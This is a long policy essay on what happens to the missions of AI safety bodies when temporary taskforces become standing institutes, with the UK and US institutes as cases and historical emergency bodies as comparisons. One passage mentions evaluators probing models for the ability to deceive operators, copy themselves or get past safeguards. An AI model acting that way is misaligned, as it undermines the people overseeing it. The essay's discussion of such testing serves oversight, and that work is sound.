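# What happens to safety missions when temporary AI taskforces become permanent agencies

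## How emergency AI taskforces became standing institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore set up equivalents, according to the OECD's AI policy register entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The British institute began as a taskforce, a temporary government team set up for one urgent task, with borrowed or fixed-term staff and special permissions. It has since been renamed three times, and it now employs about 200 people and is part of the Prime Minister's office.

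A temporary team can move fast partly because nobody expects it to last, whereas a standing institute needs a budget every year, careers for its staff and a minister willing to defend it. The oldest standing AI institute is barely three years old, so the effect of these needs on an institute's mission is still uncertain. Mission here means the purpose that staff and sponsors share and use to set priorities. Most of the relevant research predates these institutes and concerns other public bodies, so it applies to them only by analogy.

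### What the institutes do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper, gave the new body a broad purpose: to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, researchers and governments.

An evaluation is a thorough check of the properties of a model that affect safety. Staff measure how much the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. They attack its safeguards, by hand and with automated tools, to see whether a determined user could get past them. They also look for abilities that could lead people to lose control of a system, such as the ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without help. The 2023 plan also covered harms to society, including biased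 answers, manipulation and damage to democracy.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, compare this to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. The methods are similar, but a drug regulator can keep a dangerous medicine off the market, whereas the UK institute has no say over releases. The government also decided at the start that the institute would not certify any system as "safe". The institute's influence therefore depends on its findings and on who takes notice of them.

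Developers do seem to act on some of the UK institute's findings. In the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for a new head of the institute, the government claims "concrete safety improvements" at leading companies. Job advertisements tend to present the employer favourably, but the companies' own documents lend the claim some support. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from mid-2026, notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the institute found. This is good evidence that the testing finds real faults, though it doesn't show how many the testers missed.

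The institute's work extends beyond testing. It wrote Inspect, free software that researchers around the world now use to run evaluations, and launched the Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. The institute's director advises ministers on what new models mean for security and public policy, sometimes under heavy time pressure.

The American body does similar work but focuses more on national interests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified tests for national security risks, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of adversaries, searches foreign systems for back doors,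 helps industry write voluntary standards, and opposes foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

### Scarce specialists and voluntary access

In 2023, the British government argued against leaving testing to the companies, saying that developers' safety research followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as whether a model gives real help with a weapon, also require sensitive knowledge that the state does not share with companies.

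Few people have the skills to test AI models well. The UK government wrote in 2023 of an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. When a model fails a task, an unskilled team may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test was set up badly, and so may mistake a bad test for evidence of safety. An institute therefore needs people who understand the models about as well as the developers' own researchers do, along with specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking. The developers want many of the same people. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the US center, previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their designers intend.

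Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill for models to test. The British plan put information sharing "on a voluntary basis", and the US center works through voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. These agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives.

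Developers have some reason to cooperate, since they get expert testing, including tests that rely on government secrets, and some credit with officials. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. But sharing is voluntary, so a company can share late, share less or stop, and the institute cannot compel it to do otherwise. Governments have other tools, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used to block Mythos and Fable in 2026, but that power belongs to the department, not to the testing center inside it.

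### The British sequence

In April 2023 the British government created the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. The government based it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured the country's Covid-19 vaccines. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that others can build products on. Later that year the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most advanced models of the day. Ministers described the taskforce as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI.

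In November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government announced the AI Safety Institute as the "next step" after the taskforce. The founding paper reads like a plan for a lasting organization. The institute would adjust its activities within one headline mission, and its first testing priorities were "likely to expand" as it grew. Ministers made the change by policy decision, without an act of Parliament.

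A Labour government took office in July 2024 and renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The OECD dates the change to January and describes it as a broadening of the mandate.

The institute's latest move followed another change of leadership. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported that the Leader of the House of Lords announced the reorganization in a written ministerial statement on 21 July. The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, places the institute in the Cabinet Office, while its announcement two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.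 The two accounts are compatible because the new office combines No. 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

The same reorganization created the AI Taskforce, with former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance as chair, and ministers again cited the vaccine unit as a model. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy, spread AI through public services and promote growth. It is not a continuation of the 2023 taskforce. The safety institute is a separate, older body that moved into the same office.

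### The American sequence

The US government announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Its initial budget was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary profile.

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name for the US AI Safety Institute on 3 June 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The news site FedScoop wrote that its primary role appeared to be "more or less the same".

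The center took its present name, CAISSI, because of an executive order, and it tests the same class of systems as before. President Donald Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI. The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but it exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and keeps the existing legal definition of AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

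The center's own renaming almost certainly resulted from that order. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) still used the old name in July 2026. By 30 September, one day after the signing, NIST had changed the title of its general AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence* (2017). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gave the center's full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so the change came within about two weeks of the order. Older notices in NIST's news list keep the name CAISI, so both names remain in use.

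### Money, people and legal basis

| Date | Name | Host | Legal basis | Budget | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | UK science department | Government decision | £100 million at the start | – |
| Later in 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | UK science department | Government decision | From the same £100 million | – |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | UK science department | Government decision, policy paper | – | – |
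| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | UK science department | Government decision | Just under $90 million a year by mid-2026 (estimate) | About 200, over 100 of them technical (2026) |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Written ministerial statement | £120 million extra, announced October 2026 | About 200 |
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | NIST, Commerce Department | Executive decision | $10 million (March 2024) | – |
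| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary's decision | About $15 million in 2026 | Under 70 (estimate) |
| September–October 2026 | CAISSI | NIST, Commerce Department | Follows the executive order on terminology | About $15 million in 2026 | – |

The British institute has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to the Civil Service advertisement. The government describes it as the largest state technical team in the world working on AI safety and security.

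Transformer put the US center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that. The rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology. Because the loan is temporary, the funding the center can rely on is closer to $10 million, its reported budget in 2024.

Transformer also reported that the UK institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. The two estimates in the table are based on those ratios. They put the UK institute's funding at a little under $90 million (roughly £65 million) a year and the American center's staff at fewer than 70 people. Both are rough, since the staff numbers and the staff ratio may come from different months.

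The funding gap between the British institute and the US center is set to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI measures on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the institute's share was an additional £120 million ($161 million). That is more than ten times what the US center had for all of 2026. The increase in the British institute's yearly budget depends on how many years the government takes to spend the money.

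Neither country needed new legislation for any step in the table. Transformer noted that the American center's duties are not set out in statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would add them and raise funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules currently allow. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million. These institutes are permanent in that they have no planned end, which is weaker than protection in law.

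### What the two cases can test

The Commerce Department created the American body as an institute inside a standards agency that dates from 1901, so it was never formally a taskforce and had no temporary phase. Its history can show how an AI institute copes with a new administration, a small budget and changing instructions, but not what happens when emergency permissions lapse and borrowed experts must become permanent employees or leave.

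Only the British case includes a temporary AI taskforce becoming a permanent institute. With one case, researchers cannot separate the effects of becoming permanent from those of other changes between 2023 and 2026. During that period, AI models became far more capable, the government changed, and the institute's budget and staff grew along with public concern about AI. Older emergency bodies provide comparisons, but each differs from an AI institute in ways that affect what researchers can conclude from it.

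Becoming permanent may affect a taskforce in four ways, most immediately in staffing. A taskforce can borrow an expert for a year because there is an emergency, but an institute has to retain staff for years despite job offers from the companies whose models it tests.

The effect on independence is harder to predict. A secure place in government might help an institute resist pressure from developers, but it also ties the institute to a host department and to ministers with other aims. The UK institute now shares an office with a taskforce that promotes the use of AI.

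The range of tasks may also grow, since ministers are likely to send new problems to a standing team of rare specialists. Some of the new tasks would serve the original mission, but others would compete with it for the same hundred or so technical staff.

The remaining effect is on survival, the chance that the body outlives the government that created it. Both institutes have done so, but under new names, and the British one also has a new host. The four effects may also conflict. For example, an institute that accepts more tasks may win allies who protect it at the next change of government, but have less time for the work that justified creating it.

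## What makes a public body permanent

A body with no planned end is not necessarily secure. People call a public body permanent for at least four different reasons.

A public body has legal permanence when the legislature creates it and sets its duties by statute. Only another statute can then abolish it, unless the law provides an easier way. It has financial permanence when a treasury or legislature routinely renews its budget line. It has personal permanence when its posts outlast the people in them, so that staff can make a career there and are replaced when they leave. Practical permanence depends on outsiders who have built their own work around the body and would lose something if it closed.

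A body can have one of these without the others. In 1972 the US Congress passed an act creating the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science and technology. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed. Congress never repealed the act, so the office still exists in law, without a budget or staff.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, dates from 1919, but Parliament gave it no statute until the Intelligence Services Act of 1994. For those 75 years successive governments paid for it, linguists and mathematicians spent whole careers there, and the armed forces relied on its reports. Its history shows that a public body can last without a statute, though GCHQ had an unusual advantage because ministers could not buy the same intelligence elsewhere. Statistical studies of agency survival try to measure how much a statute adds to a body's life.

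Permanent posts protect a unit less than they seem to, because when a British government unit closes, its permanent civil servants usually move to other government jobs. Practical permanence is the hardest kind to measure, because no document records it. One can only ask what the body's users would do if it closed, and how much they would lose.

### What an end date does to a team

A team that becomes permanent loses its end date, and research on temporary organizations suggests what else it may lose. *A Theory of the Temporary Organization* (Lundin and Söderholm, 1995) describes these organizations with four concepts: time, task, team and transition. A temporary organization has limited time, whereas a permanent one plans as if it will always exist. Its task is its only reason for existing, while a permanent organization has broader goals. The team forms around the task, and its members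 usually have other jobs to return to. Transition is the change the team has to bring about, and once that is done, its work is finished.

The British taskforce of 2023 fits this description fairly well. Its transition was to give the state the ability to test advanced models, which it had largely lacked. A team can finish building that ability, but the testing has to continue because developers keep releasing new models. The institute that followed the taskforce therefore had a different kind of job, even where the daily work stayed the same.

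*Taking Stock of Temporary Organizational Forms* (Bakker, 2010) groups research on temporary organizations under time, task, team and context. Context includes the lasting organization around the team. A ministry that hosts a project can lend it people, keep its accounts and take over its results, so the team does not have to plan for its own future unless the project becomes a standing unit.

Deadlines affect how fast people work. In *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Gersick (1988) followed eight project groups that lasted between a week and six months. Each group settled early into a way of working and kept to it until about halfway to its deadline, then dropped it and moved ahead quickly. The timing of this change depended more on the calendar than on how much work the group had finished. A permanent institute has no halfway point, but the release dates of other people's models may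 have the same effect on a round of tests. They would do less to speed up long-term research that no release depends on. Eight short-lived groups are weak evidence about a body with 200 staff, though the inference requires only that people respond to deadlines they believe in.

Trust also forms differently in a temporary team. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and Kramer, 1996) argues that members of groups such as film crews, who barely know each other, cooperate by trusting each other's roles and reputations from the start, because they have no time to build trust gradually. A taskforce of well-known researchers could rely on that kind of trust in 2023. A permanent institute can build trust over time, because developers can see whether it has kept their secrets and expect to deal with it again. This may be the best argument for permanence when a body depends on developers'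 goodwill to see unreleased models.

Record-keeping is another strong argument for permanence. Members of a temporary team keep much of what they know in their heads, so it leaves with them when the work ends. Lundin and Söderholm treated the ending as a separate stage, in which the team has to pass on its experience to the organizations that remain. AI testing suffers badly when this handover fails, because a test result from 2024 can reveal a trend only if the team of 2026 knows which questions, tools and settings its predecessors used.

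### Two hard cases

An end date has little effect if nobody believes in it. The UN General Assembly founded the Office of the High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) with a three-year mandate from January 1951, mainly to help Europeans displaced by the Second World War. The Assembly kept renewing the mandate, usually for five years at a time, and didn't drop the time limit until December 2003, so UNHCR was legally temporary for almost 53 years.

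UNHCR was thus permanent in practice long before it received an open-ended mandate in 2003. New crises kept arising, and governments needed somebody to protect and shelter the refugees. Its staff and donors must have stopped expecting it to close decades earlier, and at that point it stopped being a taskforce in any useful sense. The new mandate did little for its finances. UNHCR still depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions, and in 2025, after donors cut back, it announced that it would lose about 3,500 posts.

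Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has strong legal protection but much less protection of other kinds. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 lets ministers dissolve the agency by regulations, without a new act, but not within the first ten years. Parliament could still repeal the Act at any time, so ten years isn't guaranteed. The power to dissolve ARIA by regulations also weakens its protection in the long run, because without that power ministers could never close the agency on their own authority.

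The Act leaves the size of ARIA's grant to ministers, so the agency has no fixed income. Its programme directors, who choose what research to fund, serve fixed terms of a few years. These posts are deliberately temporary because turnover brings in new ideas. They show that a legislature can make a body last without giving its experts permanent posts.

### Where the two AI institutes stand

Neither institute has a statute behind it, so they can differ only in the other three senses. The British institute's funding is more secure. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the autumn Budget provided another £500 million, partly for testing frontier AI, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review, in which the Treasury plans departments' budgets for several years. But the £500 million also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals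 and councils, so ministers could move money away from the institute without announcing a cut.

The American center depends on annual decisions by Congress. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for it and set no minimum, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

Both bodies have posts that outlast their holders. The British government has advertised for a new head of its institute, and the American center continued after its director stepped down in July 2026. It is less clear whether either can offer its technical staff a career.

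The British institute is more permanent in practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its Inspect software. They also count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help. But the use of Inspect is weaker evidence of reliance on the institute than it looks, because the software is open source. Its users could keep running it if the institute closed, although somebody else would have to maintain it.

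British ministers would find the institute harder to replace. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks of advanced AI. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement, and cited conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The government also promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

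Four months after the breakup, the footer of the web page with the directors' letter still placed the institute in its former department. An outdated footer is weak evidence, but the institute had clearly kept working without that department.

The British institute's access to the companies' models is less secure. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. An institute that lost access for much longer would have little new to tell ministers, however much they relied on it.

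### The British law that lapsed

Labour's Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced legislation in a July 2024 written statement that would put the institute on a statutory footing with "a permanent remit" (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). The law would also place requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

At a Financial Times conference that autumn, Kyle said the bill would come in the current session of Parliament and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, Tech Monitor reported. The bill would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which a department funds but does not run from day to day.

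The promised law had not passed when that session ended in 2026. Howse and Figueiredo reported in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* (2026) that critics feared the July breakup of Kyle's old department would stall legislation. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, including the lack of statutory powers to access models.

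Ministers have since moved further from the original plan. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a cyber security bill, but no law for the institute. On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. Reynolds argued that because the United States and China dominate frontier development, Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it made rules alone.

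That objection is to duties on developers, and it has little bearing on the other half of Kyle's promise, which was to give the institute a legal existence. Parliament could do that without requiring anything of a company. The government tied a fairly uncontroversial clause to a contested one by putting both in one bill, and the institute got neither.

A short act may not be worth the trouble. It would preserve the institute but leave it as dependent on goodwill as before. It would also fix the institute's duties in law while the technology is changing fast, so ministers would need more parliamentary time whenever they wanted to revise them. A broadly worded act would avoid most of that problem but would do less to hold ministers to the original purpose.

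### The American bill

Members of Congress have tried the narrower approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the American center a statute without any power over companies. A draft of 16 June 2026 has these main provisions:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Creation | The Commerce Secretary must establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. |
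| Purpose | The center measures risks to national and economic security, helps government and outsiders exchange information, and works to keep the United States ahead in AI. |
| Director | The Secretary appoints a qualified director within three months. The draft sets no term of office. |
| Testing | Companies may agree to classified and unclassified evaluations. The director decides whether to publish the results. |
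| Moving the center | The Secretary may study a move to another agency of the Commerce Department, or making the center an agency of its own. |
| Experts | The Secretary may hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay. |
| Money | The bill authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. |
| Regulation | The director gets no power to make or enforce rules. |
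| Expiry | The section ends five years after it becomes law. |

The draft orders the Secretary to establish a center but does not mention the one that already exists. Roll Call took the order to mean that the existing center would continue under a new name. That is the natural reading, but no clause transfers the center's current staff or its agreements with developers.

The funding in the table is not guaranteed. In the United States, an authorization permits Congress to spend up to a given sum, but a separate appropriation provides the money. Congress could pass this bill and then give the center $5 million, or give it nothing, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

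The expiry clause matters more, because it makes the legal protection temporary. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the section would expire around December 2031, about three months into fiscal 2032, the last year it funds. Expiry wouldn't necessarily close the center, since the Commerce Department runs it without a statute now and could do so again. Lawmakers may also keep renewing a limited mandate once enough people rely on the body, as UNHCR's history shows. But whoever governs in 2031 could let the protection lapse without repealing anything.

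Two other clauses could help the center last by making it more useful. One would give the director a place in any interagency discussion of AI policy that the president's office convenes, and the other would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Officials who get used to consulting the center would have a reason to defend it. The study of whether to move the center out of NIST has a less predictable effect, and the Secretary need not carry out the study. Independence might bring a larger budget, but the center would lose the protection of a long-established agency.

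The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, has argued that it would provide continuity. MeriTalk reported that at a hearing in early 2026, Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a brand-new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the center should have a statute but wanted the center to concentrate on standards. The proposal for a statute had support from both parties in Congress and from the White House, more than the British promise had by 2026.

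The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, after adopting a substitute text with technical changes. According to the committee's record, members also added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI that does AI research by itself. They did not increase the funding to match these added duties. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment and another to lift the limit of 15 experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

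*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills, lists the committee vote as the bill's latest step. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Obernolte is also working on a larger draft that combines the center's statute with safety provisions for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. That draft could repeat the British mistake, since opponents of those limits would have to vote against the center too.

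### South Korea and the European Union

South Korea has gone further than either country. Its AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The Act, which took effect in January 2026, names the institute but provides only that the science minister "may" operate one. A future minister could presumably close it without breaking the law. The American draft is stricter because the Secretary "shall" establish the center, but that duty lasts only five years, while the Korean provision has no end date.

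In the European Union, the law protects the work more than the body. The European Commission created its AI Office within one of its departments by a decision of January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which followed that summer, requires the Commission to supervise general-purpose AI models, and the Commission does this through the office. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission could rename the office, split it or move it to another department, but would still have to find staff to supervise the models. The work of the British and American institutes has no such protection, because no law requires their governments to test AI models.

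## What became of earlier emergency bodies

After past emergencies, governments often separated an emergency body from its work, much as EU law does with the AI Office. They usually closed the body and kept part of its work, but a government can also keep the body and change its work.

Four cases illustrate most of the outcomes for earlier emergency bodies. The United States closed its wartime research office and divided the work among other agencies. Britain merged its Vaccine Taskforce into a health agency. An American wartime malaria office took on other diseases and became what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The US Digital Service, a White House team that repaired government websites, became the DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's campaign to shrink the federal government.

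### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, asked President Franklin Roosevelt to let civilian scientists work on new weapons. Roosevelt approved a small committee and a year later expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) traces its growth from eight committee members to about 1,500 people. By mid-1946 it had spent over $536 million, more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, on projects including radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and the early work on the atomic bomb.

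The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush led during the Second World War, could act far faster than a peacetime agency. It hired universities and companies to do the research, so it didn't have to build laboratories. A proposal could pass review within a week, and the researchers usually started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract stated the problem and set a date for a final report, but let the researchers choose the method. Bush could take a dispute straight to the president. The heads of the research divisions were mostly unpaid volunteers.

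In August 1944, a year before the war ended, Bush gave Roosevelt a plan for closing the office, but Roosevelt was reluctant. In June 1945 his successor, Harry Truman, asked Bush to keep it running until Congress had created a permanent agency for military research. Bush advised strongly against it. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science* reproduces his reply. Bush had an understanding with Roosevelt and the congressional appropriators that the office would not outlast the war, and the scientists had volunteered on the same terms. Bush considered the most important obstacle to be old conflict-of-interest laws, which on some readings would stop a government contracting agency from using unpaid experts. He wrote that the office could not go on working as it had without those experts.

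If Bush was right, a government that makes a taskforce permanent may remove the conditions that made it work. Bush had just written a plan for a single civilian research foundation, so he was not a neutral witness, and Gross and Sampat warn that participants' accounts of OSRD may reflect their own policy aims. But others also worried about the legal problem. The Academy was setting up a research board to fill the gap after OSRD, and the Budget Bureau suggested appointing the board's members as unpaid government officials. Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, refused, partly because the same laws would have applied to them.

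The Army and Navy had asked for that board in November 1944, as a stopgap until Congress acted. Jewett hoped the arrangement would prove good enough to keep, and told Congress that an agency created by statute in a hurry would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate". Several naval officers wanted a statute because it would be hard to undo, whereas a board funded by the services could lose its money whenever a new Secretary took office. The president's budget director objected that weapons research would escape the president's control, and in March 1945 Roosevelt barred any transfer of funds. The services dissolved the board a year later. The plan failed because those involved could not agree on who should control the research, although they all agreed that it should continue.

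Existing and new agencies then took over the work they wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission took charge of nuclear research, the armed services ran weapons research, and in the summer of 1946 Congress created an Office of Naval Research. Time magazine reported that the Army and Navy had become universities' new funders, with naval contracts worth $600,000 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone. Congress debated Bush's proposed foundation for five years, and by the time it acted, other agencies were already doing most of the work planned for the foundation.

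OSRD's medical research went to the National Institute of Health (NIH), where its purpose changed. *Early Years of NIH Research Grants* (Allen, 1980), a memoir by one of the two officials who set up the grants office, recalls that NIH took over 66 wartime projects. The new grants chief, Cassius Van Slyke, replaced their contracts with grants because he thought quarterly financial and scientific reports were a burden on researchers. Many of the projects used a lot of penicillin, whose price fell just as they moved, so NIH had money left over. It wrote to medical school deans inviting requests and received a great many. During the war, military needs had determined what OSRD funded. Afterwards, researchers mostly proposed the topics themselves, as *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) points out.

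The medical committee closed at the end of 1946, according to the journal Hektoen International (2022). OSRD formally lasted another year. In *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Truman (1947) ordered it closed on 31 December 1947 and transferred its remaining staff, contracts and records to the military solely to finish winding it up.

Closing OSRD scattered fewer people than its size suggests, because universities and companies employed most of the scientists who worked on its projects. Some of the laboratories it funded, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, still exist. If an AI institute that employs its own testers closed, it would not leave working laboratories behind in the same way, and many of its staff would probably go to the companies whose models they had tested.

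### The Vaccine Taskforce

British officials proposed the Vaccine Taskforce in March 2020, and the government set it up as a temporary unit in the business department. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, chaired it without pay from May to December. The prime minister set three aims: to secure vaccines for the British population, to help supply other countries, and to prepare Britain for future pandemics. Preparing for future pandemics, unlike securing vaccines, has no obvious end.

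The Vaccine Taskforce brought in people from industry who knew how drug companies negotiate. Ministers also let it buy "at risk", which meant paying for several vaccines before trials had shown which worked, and accepting that some of the money would be wasted. By the end of October 2021 it had spent £3.3 billion on developing and buying vaccines, according to a National Audit Office figure that the government repeated in a written answer to Parliament, *Vaccine Taskforce* (2022). Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other European country.

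In June 2022 the health secretary announced that the taskforce would join the UK Health Security Agency, which protects the public from infectious diseases and other hazards. Markson (2022) reported in *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency* that staff would move to a new directorate in October, while the job of attracting vaccine factories to Britain would go to a separate office for the life sciences. By January 2025 the work had been reorganized again. Alexandra Jones, a senior official, agreed in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the health agency, the health department and the science department now shared the taskforce's duties.

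Bingham had been warning about the state's lack of expertise since before the merger. In a speech reported by the University of Oxford (2021), Bingham said that the government lacked the knowledge to tell "money-grabbing opportunism" from valuable corporate behavior. In July 2022, Bingham cited the health agency's advertisement for a director of the new vaccine unit as proof that the government had not learned to recruit people with scientific and commercial experience, according to *Government 'shouldn't be scrambling' for external hires, Kate Bingham says* (Markson, 2022). By November, Bingham was accusing ministers of "dismantling" the taskforce's systems and letting Britain fall behind the European Union, according to *Former Covid vaccine tsar warns UK 'dismantling' systems for fighting future pandemics* (Woodcock, 2022).

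The government responded that the merger would preserve the taskforce's "innovative approaches, skills and operating model". In its closing statement to the Inquiry, the UK Health Security Agency (2025) counted the taskforce among the organizations whose expertise it had brought together. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because an agency can take over every post and still lose the people who knew how to negotiate with a drug company. Many of them had joined for the emergency and had careers to go back to.

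The taskforce asked for a permanent system while it was still succeeding, so the case for one does not rest only on the hindsight of former leaders, who tend to think that things got worse after they left. In December 2020 it gave ministers a report calling for a permanent system to develop, make and supply vaccines quickly (Wise, 2024, *BMJ*). The report stayed unpublished until Clive Dix, another former head of the taskforce, sent it to a parliamentary committee in 2024. LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023) adds that a planned national vaccine manufacturing center was sold and mothballed. Ministers evidently valued the taskforce model even though they did not keep the original, because they copied it for cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction.

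In April 2026, Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, credited the "excellent work" of the temporary taskforces and warned against letting the capability wither. *Module 4 Chair's Statement* recommends an expert panel to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs. It also recommends plans for setting up new taskforces rapidly when they are needed, but does not ask for a standing one. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, responded the same day in a written statement to Parliament, praising the "unprecedented speed" of the vaccine effort (Starmer, 2026).

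Hallett's proposal is a middle course between closing an emergency body and keeping it. A small panel costs little and can keep plans up to date for years, but it cannot keep a team of negotiators practised. In the next pandemic, ministers would still have to find negotiators outside government, which is what Bingham had objected to.

### Malaria Control in War Areas

The US Public Health Service created the Office of Malaria Control in War Areas in 1942, when the military was training large numbers of men in the southeastern states, often on bases surrounded by mosquitoes that could carry malaria. States and counties normally handled mosquito control, but the war gave federal staff the money and a reason to join in. They worked with local health departments and trained their staff, and from about 1943 they sprayed the insides of houses with DDT, then a new insecticide.

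Like most wartime offices, the malaria office was due to close when the fighting stopped. The journalist Becky Little credits its survival to Joseph Mountin, a Public Health Service physician who decided that it should deal with more than malaria. On 1 July 1946 it became the Communicable Disease Center. CDC's *Development of Communicable Disease Center* (1946), an article in the center's own bulletin, set out a plan to keep some of the old office's training and field investigations and to add disease prevention work that no federal service then provided. The center stayed in Atlanta rather than moving to Washington.

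Mountin's choice was practical because the office already had engineers, insect specialists, laboratories and working relations with health officials across the South, all of which were useful against other diseases, such as typhus. The wider purpose therefore used skills the staff already had. This is a more promising start than adopting a purpose that requires a different staff.

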